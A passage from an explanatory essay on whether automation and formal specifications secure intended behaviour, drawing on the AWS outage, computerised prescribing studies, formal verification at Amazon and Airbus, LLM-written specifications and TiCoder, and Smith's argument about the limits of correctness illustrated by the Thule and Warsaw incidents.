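The repair took just over two and a half hours, and by then other systems had problems. The software that manages Amazon's servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and so many attempts timed out and rejoined the queue that it made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service, and engineers switched off part of that automation too. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. As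 Bainbridge predicted, Amazon's staff were left with the tasks nobody had automated, and they had to do them while their usual tools were failing.

### Computerised prescribing

Hospitals offer better evidence on whether the errors that automation adds outweigh those it removes. In computerised prescribing, doctors enter orders for drugs and tests into a computer, so pharmacists no longer have to decipher handwriting. The computer can also warn about allergies or drugs that interact badly.

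Early studies reported that errors fell by between 17% and 81%. *Chemotherapy prescribing errors* cites a pooled analysis of 12 studies in which the odds of a medication error were 66% lower with computerised prescribing (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). But fewer errors do not always mean less harm. PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government health agency, summarises a study of children in hospital in which fewer serious errors got past the staff, but injuries from drugs did not fall overall. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not fall either, even though the system had features meant to prevent them.

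Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, looked for errors that the computer made more likely. They studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004, using interviews, focus groups, observation on the wards and a survey of 261 junior doctors. They found 22 types of risk. Here are some of them:

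- The screen listed the doses that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors took them for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram units, a doctor might order 10. In the survey, 73% had used the display to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug.
- Changing a dose and cancelling the old one were separate steps, so a patient could receive both. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens.
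- Antibiotic orders generally ran out after three days. The reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, but doctors were now working mainly from the electronic one. In the previous three months, 83% had seen an unintended gap in treatment.
- A surgeon might want a test at seven "tomorrow". If the intern entered the order after midnight, the computer scheduled it a day late.

The last example is a small specification failure. The computer applied the definition of "tomorrow" correctly, but the people on the night shift meant the coming morning.

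The study is limited because Koppel and colleagues asked about risks rather than counting harmed patients and did not compare the system with paper orders, and because pharmacists reviewed every order before it went out. The abstract states that three quarters of the doctors had observed each of the risks, and that the risks therefore occurred at least weekly. But the survey covered only 10 of the 22 risks. For the eight with published figures, between 51% and 92% of doctors, depending on the risk, had encountered the problem in the past three months, and between 22% and 55% encountered it a few times a week or more.

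Later that year, *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reported a more alarming result among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital for specialist care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced computerised prescribing, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

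Delay probably caused the increase in deaths, since even a correct prescription can arrive too late for a child in intensive care. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, explain that doctors spent more time entering orders and less with patients, and that drugs once kept at the bedside were now in the hospital pharmacy. The hospital had also installed the whole system in six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005).

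A later American study, *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, found no change in the death rate after an emergency department introduced computerised prescribing. Those patients were critically ill too, so the severity of illness can't by itself explain the rise in deaths in Pittsburgh. A better explanation is the way the hospital introduced the system and changed its handling of drugs. But Han and colleagues compared one hospital with itself, over periods that covered different seasons, so they could not separate the effect of the software from that of everything else that changed. Their result is a serious warning about a bad installation, but weak evidence that computerised prescribing in general kills children.

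### Whether better design is enough

People who favour automation reply that these are mostly design faults, which engineers can fix. Koppel and colleagues themselves write that many of the problems they found are "easily corrected", and showing the patient's name on every screen would not take a breakthrough. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and to act only once each time the angle gets too steep. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide but planned to bring them back once it had fixed the fault, since it considers such automation crucial for keeping so many records up to date.

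Woods and Sarter would accept part of this view, but they think it is a mistake to blame accidents on either human error or too much automation, and they see no progress in replacing "pilot error" with "designer error". They want displays that clearly show what the automation is doing and will do next, and they praise the moving map, which lets pilots check their route at a glance. They doubt that adding another alarm after each accident will help, because a crew in trouble already has too many.

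The other reply is that the new errors may do less harm than the old ones. If computerised prescribing cuts 100 errors to 34, those 34 would have to be about three times as harmful on average to cancel the benefit, even if all of them were new. This argument is strong when the count includes the new errors, but a count of wrong prescriptions may leave out an antibiotic that lapsed unnoticed or a drug that came late. This objection applies less to the accident totals for newer airliners and Waymo's cars, which favour automation.

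Better design doesn't solve the problem of practice, because supervisors of a more reliable system step in less often and are less prepared when they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. But commercial pressure often leads companies to train less. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach pilots the new cockpits. According to KNKT, Boeing needed MCAS on the 737 MAX partly so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s and their pilots could switch to it without any simulator sessions.

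## The view that precise specifications and proofs can secure intended behaviour

If automation moves errors to designers, designers need a way to find those errors before anyone depends on the machine. Many computer scientists believe that *formal methods* can provide one. These involve describing a system in mathematical notation and checking the description by calculation, much as an engineer calculates whether a bridge will hold before building it.

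### Dijkstra's division of labour

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra separated two questions in a debate that Denning (1989) introduced in *Teaching Computing Science*. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a machine that meets the specification is the machine people want. The "correctness problem" is how to design a machine that meets the specification. Dijkstra wanted the specification to act as a "logical firewall" between the two.

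Dijkstra separated the pleasantness problem, whether a specification describes a system people want, from the correctness problem, whether a program meets its specification. He thought the first needs psychology and experiment, while the second needs symbol manipulation. For example, a town council buying parking meters can decide whether the first ten minutes should be free by asking drivers and trying it out for a month. A programmer can establish that the program charges nothing for those ten minutes without meeting any drivers. The separation also helps locate mistakes, because if the meter overcharges people even though the program provably meets its specification, the mistake must be in the specification or in something the proof took for granted.

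Dijkstra's claim is fairly modest, since he never said that a proof could solve the pleasantness problem. Terry Winograd, another computer scientist in the debate, complained that this left all the hard work of writing a suitable specification to somebody else. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson called the firewall "more apparent than real", especially for software that acts on the physical world.

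### What a proof covers

The specification of a small program usually has two parts. A *precondition* states what must be true before the program runs, and a *postcondition* states what must be true afterwards. For a withdrawal from a bank account, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance, and the postcondition that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount. A proof covers only runs that satisfy the precondition, so it places no limits on what the program does when a customer asks for more than the balance. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, programmers write "requires" before a precondition and "ensures" before a postcondition, as *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) explains.

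Without a proof, programmers test a program on some inputs and hope it works on the rest. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, repeated a well-known warning that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence. He argued that if a hammer works on the smallest and largest nails in a range, people can safely assume it works on those in between, but that they can't assume the same of a program, because changing a single bit can drastically change the result. Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion per second.

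Dijkstra used a chessboard to show how a proof can settle a question without checking every case. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Each domino covers one white square and one black square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the numbers of white and black squares left are unequal and the dominoes can't cover them. The same argument applies to the infinitely many rectangular boards whose sides are an even number of squares long.

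For a program that repeats a step, the equivalent of the colouring is a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true however often the step runs. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It starts with a counter i and a total s, both at 0. As long as i is less than n, it raises i by one and adds the new i to s. The postcondition is s = n(n+1)/2, and a suitable invariant is that s = i(i+1)/2 and i is at most n. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists what Dafny must prove:

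- The invariant holds at the start. Here both sides of the formula are 0, and n can't be negative.
- Each repetition preserves it. The new total is i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, the same formula with i+1 in place of i. The step runs only while i is less than n, so i never passes n.
- When the loop ends, the invariant gives the postcondition. At that point i equals n, so s = n(n+1)/2.

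Those checks cover every n, but somebody has to find the invariant, and Dafny can reject a correct program if the programmer hasn't supplied a strong enough one. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* reports that researchers regard writing such annotations as the main bottleneck. AI is reducing this work. According to Lahiri, an AI-assisted system called VeriStruct has verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules, including linked lists and hash maps.

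### Verified software in use

A *compiler* translates the program that people write into instructions for a processor. If it translates wrongly, even a correct program can misbehave. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves what the original program does. *Software is infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert allowed Airbus to improve its software's worst-case execution time, the longest the software can take to run, by 12%. This matters in an aircraft because calculations have deadlines. A compiler speeds up a program by rearranging it, and engineers can accept bolder rearrangements if they have a proof that the results stay the same. However, the 12% figure comes from a presentation slide, which is weaker evidence than a published measurement.

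Amazon's cloud division has benefited in a similar way. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes changes to an encryption program that let one type of processor handle up to 94% more work, and a proof that the faster version was still correct. Amazon also used proofs for Cedar, a language in which its customers write rules about who may see or change what.

Some developers generate the program from the specification instead of writing it separately. In the 3DGen system, AI agents turn the prose description of a network message format into a formal specification, and a tool then generates code that provably follows it. Lahiri reports that this has produced code for reading 20 standard formats, including those that computers use to look up internet addresses.

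Bernardi and colleagues point out that such successes are hard to measure, because prevented failures can't be counted. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, compared defects per thousand lines of delivered code. The average was 7.5 at organisations with the least disciplined development process and 1.05 at those with the most disciplined. A project by Praxis, a company that uses formal methods, had 0.04. This compares one project with averages for many, and Praxis may also have had unusually good programmers. The figure shows that formal methods are compatible with very few defects, but not how much they contributed to the low rate.

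Hall himself considers proof no more of a guarantee than testing, and "in many cases far less of one". He thinks the greater benefit comes from writing the specification.

### Design errors at Amazon

Amazon's engineers often check a design instead of the finished code. Their 2015 article *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes how one of them, T.R., checked the design of the database DynamoDB. He had already tested the database with simulated network failures, run it for long periods under heavy load, and found several errors by writing proofs by hand. He then described the design in TLA+, a notation based on simple set theory, and ran a *model checker*, a program that works through every sequence of events the description allows.

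The model checker found a way for the database to lose data that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The shortest sequence that led to the loss had 35 steps. If only two things could happen at each step, a random test would hit one particular sequence of 35 about once in 34 billion attempts. Amazon's storage service S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests a second, and at that rate a one-in-34-billion event happens about every nine hours.

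By 2015 Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers reportedly learned it in two to three weeks, but Brooker and Desai later wrote that many struggled with it. Amazon therefore adopted P, a notation closer to ordinary programming. P helped engineers remove several design errors when they changed S3 so that reads would always return the latest version of a file.

These accounts come from Amazon engineers who promote the methods, and include no comparison with similar teams that did not use them. The DynamoDB error is still good evidence, because the engineers had tried the usual methods on the same design without finding it.

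In October 2025, the race between Enactors left customers unable to reach the same database, DynamoDB. A model checker can find such races if somebody has modelled the programs involved, but it would have helped less with the congestion that followed as servers reconnected. Amazon's engineers wrote in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to predict such slowdowns from a model. Brooker and Desai say that they increasingly use simulations to predict them.

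### What the proofs assume

Every proof relies on unproved assumptions. Bernardi and colleagues give two almost identical programs, one in Haskell and one in OCaml, for calculating a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number. For 30, the Haskell program returns the right answer, about 2.7 × 10³², while the OCaml program returns about 4.6 × 10¹⁷. OCaml's ordinary integers have a maximum size, and a result that exceeds it wraps round to another number. A proof that assumes integers can grow without limit would therefore hold for the Haskell program but not for the OCaml one.

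The systems above each rest on further assumptions:

| System | What people showed | What they took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The translated program keeps the behaviour of the original | The original is right, and the mathematical descriptions of the language and the processor are accurate |
| DynamoDB's design | No sequence of modelled events loses data, for a system of limited size | Larger systems behave the same way, the model includes every relevant event, and the code follows the design |
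| Cedar | A version in Dafny has certain security properties | The version customers use, in another language, behaves the same |
| 3DGen's message readers | The code follows the formal description | The formal description matches the prose standard |

Engineers can check some of these assumptions by other means. Amazon runs both versions of Cedar on the same inputs and compares the results. It also has a tool that checks records of a running system's behaviour against its specification.

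Other assumptions concern the environment, the E in Jackson's formula. Amazon's engineers write these down, such as the assumption that a process keeps its stored values unless it restarts or its code changes them. Radiation made that assumption false in the Airbus A320. Writing the assumption down gives a reviewer something definite to question, though it wouldn't have stopped the radiation.

### Finding mistakes by writing the specification

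Advocates have several answers to Winograd's complaint that the hard work lies in the specification. Hall replies that writing a formal specification is a good way to find mistakes, because it raises questions that people would otherwise put off until they write the code. For example, to formalise the parking meter rule "the first ten minutes are free", someone has to decide whether a driver who stays eleven minutes pays for one minute or for eleven, and whether she gets another ten free minutes if she drives round the block and parks again.

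Amazon's engineers used to design for the normal case and then try to imagine what might go wrong, but they stopped long before they had considered every possibility. With TLA+, they first state what must always be true, such as that the system never loses saved data, and then use the model checker to look for violations.

A specification is also usually much shorter than the code, so people can read all of it. Amazon wanted to describe the essence of a design in a few hundred lines. The condition for a correct sorting program fits on one line, whatever its method. But this advantage shrinks as systems grow. Hall admits that all large formal specifications are "unacceptably cluttered" and that the people who most need to read them often can't. A hospital, for example, may have to rely on a programmer to judge whether the specification describes its wards correctly.

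Developers can also test a specification before writing the program. Hall recommends checking it for contradictions and animating it, which means running it as a simple model so customers can watch what it does. In one project he describes, developers found 57 specification errors while designing the system's overall structure, and only one survived into operation.

### Soundness and completeness

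*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) measures the quality of specifications by testing them. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects wrong behaviour. Neither property is enough alone, because a specification that accepts all behaviour is sound and one that rejects all behaviour is complete.

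To measure this, Lahiri starts with a few inputs for which people have written down the right output. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every right output. He then changes the outputs to make wrong ones and calculates:

completeness = changed outputs that the specification rejects ÷ changed outputs tried

His main example is the GPT-4 specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which experts rated "strong" although an empty list satisfies it. Besides forbidding repeats, it requires that for every x:

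x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists

In one test the lists are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, and the right result is 4, 5. The specification accepts that result, so it is sound on this test. It also rejects a result of just 6, because 6 isn't in the second list. But it accepts 4 alone, 5 alone and an empty result, because the arrow ⇒ requires everything in the result to be in both lists but doesn't require everything in both lists to be in the result. The specification's completeness score was only 0.6.

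If ⇔ ("if and only if") replaces ⇒, the result must contain 4 and 5 and nothing else, but it can still list them in either order. Swapping two numbers may therefore produce another right answer, which is one reason Lahiri uses the fraction of changes that a specification rejects instead of requiring it to reject every change.

Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels. It exposed at least two more specifications that were labelled "strong" but were too weak. One, for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result. A program could return a million for a list of people's ages and still satisfy it. The tool also found mistakes in the tests, including one that gave 25 as the cube of 5, which the specification rightly rejected.

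The method's weakness is that it depends on those tests. None of the collection's three tests for the common-elements task uses a list with repeated numbers, so they can't show what the user wants from the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. The specification requires a single 2, but somebody comparing two shopping baskets might want both.

### Asking the user

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, looks for such cases and has the user resolve them. A language model writes several candidate programs for the same request, along with some test cases. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test to find where they disagree. Given the lists above, some candidates might return a single 2 and others two 2s. TiCoder shows the user one of these answers, the user says whether it is right, and TiCoder discards the candidates that don't fit the reply.

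It chooses the question by a score, which is the size of the smaller group of candidates divided by the size of the larger. If ten candidates split five to five, the score is 1, and either reply removes half of them. If they split nine to one, the score is 0.11, and the likely reply removes only one.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this on 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but only six worked in industry and nine were in academia. Each did three short tasks, one with each version of the assistant. In each, they had to pick the correct program from an original set of five, four of which had bugs. With no help, they judged correctly 40% of the time. When they first answered yes or no to two test cases, this rose to 84% (p = 0.001). They also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

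When participants had to supply the right output themselves, the rate was 64%, not significantly better than with no help. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as a suggested answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it.

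A study of 15 people can show that the effect probably exists, but it gives only a rough idea of its size. Here, 40% is six people and 84% is about thirteen. Some of the gain also came from having fewer programs to choose from. Correct replies reduced the choice from five programs to three or four, which would raise the success rate of blind guessing from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The tasks were beginners' exercises, and the researchers had selected test cases that would expose at least one bug. Participants were also judging programs against a goal someone else had given them. People still working out what they want may find the questions harder to answer, or more useful.

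Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on hundreds of programming problems with a simulated user who always replied correctly. On one collection, a single yes-or-no question raised the accuracy of GPT-4's first choice from 67% to 82%. Real users make mistakes, and a wrong reply makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

TiCoder also depends on the candidate programs giving different outputs. If a shopkeeper wants both 2s and every candidate returns only one, TiCoder does not favour a question that would reveal the mistake.

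## The view that no formal specification fully captures what people want

People who hold this view think every method of checking specifications has a limit like TiCoder's, because each method compares one description with another, while people care about what happens in the world. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued this in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a congress of physicians worried about accidental nuclear war.

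### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the warning because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They launched no counter-attack. The radar signals had been reflecting off the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

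Smith saw no reason to think that proving the warning program correct would have prevented the alarm. Suppose the specification had told the computer to raise the alarm whenever radar echoes matched a certain pattern. Engineers could have proved that the program did this for every possible signal, and it would still have raised the false alarm if the moon's echoes matched the pattern.

### What a proof leaves out

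Before people can write a program, they have to decide which features of the world matter to it. Smith calls the result a model. The model behind an automatic traffic light includes how long vehicles take to cross the junction and how much metal they contain, because detectors under the road respond to metal. Bicycles contain too little, so cyclists often have trouble with these lights. Smith also once saw the cross traffic get a green light when a tractor was only halfway across.

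Designers could add bicycles and tractors to the model, but they would still leave something out, such as a funeral procession. Smith thinks this is unavoidable, and also useful, because nobody could work with a description that included everything. But actions take place in the whole world, so when the light changes, it changes for everyone at the junction, including those the designers left out.

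Programmers write both the program and its specification in the model's terms. A proof shows that the two agree, so it can't reveal anything that both leave out. Simulations have the same limit because they run on the model too. Smith knew of no theory of the relation between models and the world. He wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

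Even in arithmetic, a specification can fail to capture what a programmer wants. In another of Smith's examples, a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She proves that her program does this, tries it on 14 hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If she adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. If she then rules out negative numbers, no program can meet the specification for 13, because 13 is prime.

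### Whose intention counts

Smith also asked whose intention a correct program has to serve. He imagined a chain of people, each of whom turns the previous person's wish into a more precise one:

- The public wants peace.
- The president thinks that this means a strong defence.
- The defence department thinks that a strong defence means nuclear weapons.
- The weapons designers ask for control systems that monitor radar signals.
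- The computer companies have to respond to six kinds of radar pattern.
- The engineers have to build amplifiers with certain characteristics.
- A technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four.

The technician can do exactly what the engineers asked and still leave the public less safe. Smith does not say whose intention should count. Choosing the intention of the people responsible for the system doesn't help much, because everyone from the president down is responsible for part of it.

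Proofs are easiest at the bottom of the chain, where the requests are precise. Smith thought this would tempt designers to specify the machine's internal actions instead of their effects. Engineers might be able to prove that a system raises the voltage on a certain wire by three volts, but people want it to launch a missile only if an attack is real.

### A false fact in a valid argument

Jackson's formula, E, S ⊢ R, puts Smith's problem in a form that engineers can use. The facts about the environment and the machine's specification must together imply the requirement. For the warning system, a simple version would be:

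- R: The alarm sounds only when missiles are coming.
- S: The computer sounds the alarm only when radar echoes match the missile pattern.
- E: Only missiles produce echoes that match the pattern.

The reasoning is valid because R follows from E and S, but E is false because the moon can also produce such echoes. Proving that the program meets S does not correct that mistake.

Some requirements cannot be met by any specification until someone changes the environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect who pressed which button or who got out, so no program can make it meet this requirement.

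### The Warsaw landing

The Lufthansa accident of September 1993 shows how a false fact can defeat a system that works as designed. In the simplified version that Easterbrook uses, the computer decides whether the aircraft is on the runway by sensing whether its wheels are turning. The real logic was more complicated. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the A320's three means of slowing down each had their own conditions:

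| Device | What the aircraft's systems required |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs turning faster than a speed that the computer calculated |

It took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress each shock absorber.

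Other pilots had warned of sudden changes in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The control tower was still reporting a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front was passing, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, well above its limit of 10. The extra speed and the tailwind meant that it reached the runway very fast.

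The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft was still moving fast enough for its wings to carry much of its 59 tonnes. For nine seconds, too little weight rested on the left leg to compress its shock absorber. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they didn't work, and he asked his colleague for help. The crew also selected full reverse thrust, but a lock they could not override kept the engines from responding.

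The left shock absorber did not compress until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the aircraft had slowed from its first contact at the average rate it reached later, it would have stopped at about the end of the runway.

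For reverse thrust, the designers' reasoning must have been roughly this:

- R: The crew can use reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the ground, and not in the air.
- S: The computer permits reverse thrust if and only if both main shock absorbers are compressed.
- E: Both main shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.

E describes most landings reasonably well, but it was false for those nine seconds. It was also most likely to fail when the crew most needed to brake, because a fast aircraft gets more lift from its wings and so puts less weight on its wheels.

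In *From Worlds to Machines*, the software engineering researcher Axel van Lamsweerde names a different assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This can fail when tyres slide on a film of water, and the investigators thought the aircraft's tyres had probably slid from the start. Sliding may explain why the wheel brakes came on so late. But reverse thrust did not depend on wheel speed, so the assumption about weight on the legs better explains why reverse thrust was delayed.

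One could also say that E was true and the requirement was wrong. If "on the ground" means both legs are bearing weight, the aircraft wasn't on the ground until the ninth second, and the mistake was to make the crew wait that long. But under a looser rule that required only one compressed leg, an aircraft that touched one wheel and bounced might open its reversers in the air.

The investigators named the crew's decisions, rather than this logic, as the main cause, since the pilots did not react to the tailwind and could still have broken off the landing. They listed the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual as contributing factors, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

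### How specifications miss intentions

There are at least six ways for a specification to miss an intention, and a single failure can involve several of them.

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it during its landing attempt. Nobody knows for certain why. Leveson, who thinks that components in such accidents usually work as specified, describes the most likely explanation in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Each of the three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software probably treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up. The lander would then have hit the ground at 22 metres per second (about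 80 kilometres per hour).

The requirements did include a general instruction to guard against premature touchdown signals, so one could argue that the program violated its specification. But the programmers lacked a particular fact they needed to carry out that instruction. Daniel Berry, in *Formal Methods*, warns that omissions like this are hard to see in a formal specification. Writing one helps people find wrong statements more than missing ones.

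In January 1995 an experimental jet, the X-31, spun out of control and crashed in California. The pilot parachuted out with serious injuries. *Build-Up of Ice Blamed in Test Flight Crash of X-31 Jet* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that ice on an unheated airspeed probe had caused it to send incorrect data to the computers that helped fly the plane. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who flew a light aircraft, pointed out that ice on such probes is ordinary. His own plane would never have crashed that way, because its probe did not feed a computer that controlled the flight. By connecting the probe to such a computer, the X-31's designers made the plane's safety depend on an assumption that pilots knew to be unreliable.

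A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. That would usually have been good enough, but a stuck valve can stay open with or without current. The gap between a proxy and the goal can also widen when a system optimizes the proxy strongly.

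**Ambiguous wording.** The instruction to "remove duplicates" from the couple's wedding lists could be read two ways, and even more careful wording may not settle every case. Jackson considers how to define "mother" in a program about family relationships. "Mother" alone may or may not include stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "natural mother" leaves surrogate mothers in doubt. "Genetic mother" seems precise, but Jackson worried in 1997 that genetic engineering might one day give a child more than one. Children born after mitochondrial donation now have a little DNA from a second woman.

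A programmer who has never heard of surrogacy won't think to ask about it. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, describes checking requirements as highly dependent on knowledge of the field.

Smith imagines a company that orders a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract requires it to keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, hold half a cubic metre and use no more than 200 watts. A machine could meet all of these requirements and still weigh over a ton, make a terrible noise or fling projectiles when someone opens the door. The company could ban those three side effects, but it would never finish the list. The contract can also be too strict. If a customer puts a running toaster inside, the temperature rises above 6 degrees and a perfectly good refrigerator violates the contract.

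**Intentions that conflict or change.** Telephone companies offered call forwarding and call barring as separate features, and Jackson notes that combining them sometimes had surprising and potentially harmful results. Suppose a father bars calls from the family phone to an expensive chat line, and his son forwards incoming calls to that line. When a friend rings, call forwarding requires a connection that call barring forbids. Even if each feature is specified flawlessly, somebody still has to decide whose wish prevails.

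Berry describes a bank that automates its work for convenience. The bank finds it can serve more customers, advertises for them, and soon has more than its staff could handle by hand. At first the staff could have worked with pen and paper during a computer failure, but now a failure stops the bank. The specification may not have changed, but the system it describes is no longer reliable enough.

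### Are specifications useless or only incomplete?

Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, thinks Smith's argument proves much less than Smith claims. He objects that leaving things out of a description does not make it false. If someone says her jacket is red, that can be true even though she hasn't mentioned the pockets. He also argues that people must have some access to the world apart from their models, or they could never tell whether a model fits, and that this access sometimes lets them put the facts directly into the specification.

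Ladkin's best examples are mathematical. If people want a program that finds the largest number that divides two given numbers, mathematics fully defines what they want, and a proof can cover everything except the hardware. A specification can allow for broken hardware by stating that either the hardware has failed or the answer is right. But Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point of other systems, including missile warning systems and machines that dispense drugs.

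He is right that a specification can be incomplete and still do its job. In Jackson's formula, E only has to be true and strong enough to imply R; it doesn't have to describe the whole world. But the statement about the jacket covers only one jacket, and engineers usually need general statements. "Only missiles produce such echoes" is a claim about everything in the sky, including objects nobody has thought of, and it is false because the moon also produces such echoes.

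The view is therefore too strong if it covers all specifications. For closed tasks such as sorting numbers or finding a common divisor, a specification can settle what counts as a right answer. For open-ended tasks, Smith's argument is good, because designers need general facts about the world and can't check those facts against every case. Such a system won't necessarily fail, since the exceptions may be rare or harmless, but a proof alone can't show how often they will occur.

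Smith, who makes this argument, still calls proofs very useful, because people often find mistakes while attempting one. Hall says the same of writing a specification. Smith regards a proof as extra insurance on top of experience with the system in real use. Berry suggests that much of the benefit of a formal specification comes from doing the job twice, since people who write the specification and then the code can learn from their first attempt. If so, writing a second version of the program might bring a similar gain.

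Berry once worked for a company that sold formal methods. Its rule of thumb was that a formal specification of the requirements could double the cost of development, and that proofs about the requirements and the design could multiply it by ten. Berry thinks the extra expense is worthwhile when a failure could kill people, but that for most software it is enough to have colleagues inspect the work, which adds at most 15% to the cost.

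### Writing down and monitoring assumptions

Supporters of formal methods reply that engineers can state the facts they rely on and then question each one. Van Lamsweerde's example is an electronic handbrake that should come off when the driver wants to set off. No sensor can detect what she wants, so the computer releases the brake when a sensor reports that the engine is speeding up. This works if four assumptions hold:

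- The driver presses the accelerator if and only if she wants to set off.
- The engine speeds up if and only if she presses the accelerator.
- The sensor reports this if and only if it happens.
- The brake comes off if and only if the computer sends the signal.

Engineers test an assumption by supposing it is false and looking for events that could make it so. They trace these events back to causes specific enough for an expert to judge how likely and serious they are. Van Lamsweerde finds that the second assumption fails when the air conditioning starts, because this also speeds up the engine. On a hot day, the brake could come off while the driver is waiting for a friend. The designers might add a button or make the computer ignore that case.

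This works well against carelessness. It might well have helped with the Mars Polar Lander, since engineers already knew about the false signal. It helps less with possibilities that nobody thinks of. Berry quotes a colleague's warning that formal methods can simply move a misunderstanding from the program into the specification, where customers may find it harder to spot.

A system can also monitor its assumptions while it runs. During the nine-second delay at Warsaw, the recorded height above the ground was 0 feet except for one second, when it was 2 feet. A program that compared this reading with the state of the shock absorbers could have detected that something was wrong, but the designers would still have had to decide what it should do next. Relying on the height reading might open the reversers during a bounce, while relying on the shock absorbers would have left the aircraft rolling.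 The monitor would itself have depended on the assumption that the height reading was accurate.

Another option is to write the assumption into the specification as a condition. Ladkin recommends this for systems that involve people, for example "if the crew does its part, the aircraft will behave as follows". Such a statement can be perfectly rigorous and still not prevent an accident. A specification that the A320 would stop in time if the crew respected the tailwind limit would still have been true in the Warsaw accident, because the crew exceeded the limit. Investigators could use the condition to decide where to look afterwards.

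Designers often can't exclude the awkward cases. Jackson recalls that early pendulum clocks ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Their makers could have specified that the clocks were for use in only one season, but nobody would have wanted such a clock, so the makers had to invent a pendulum that compensated for temperature.

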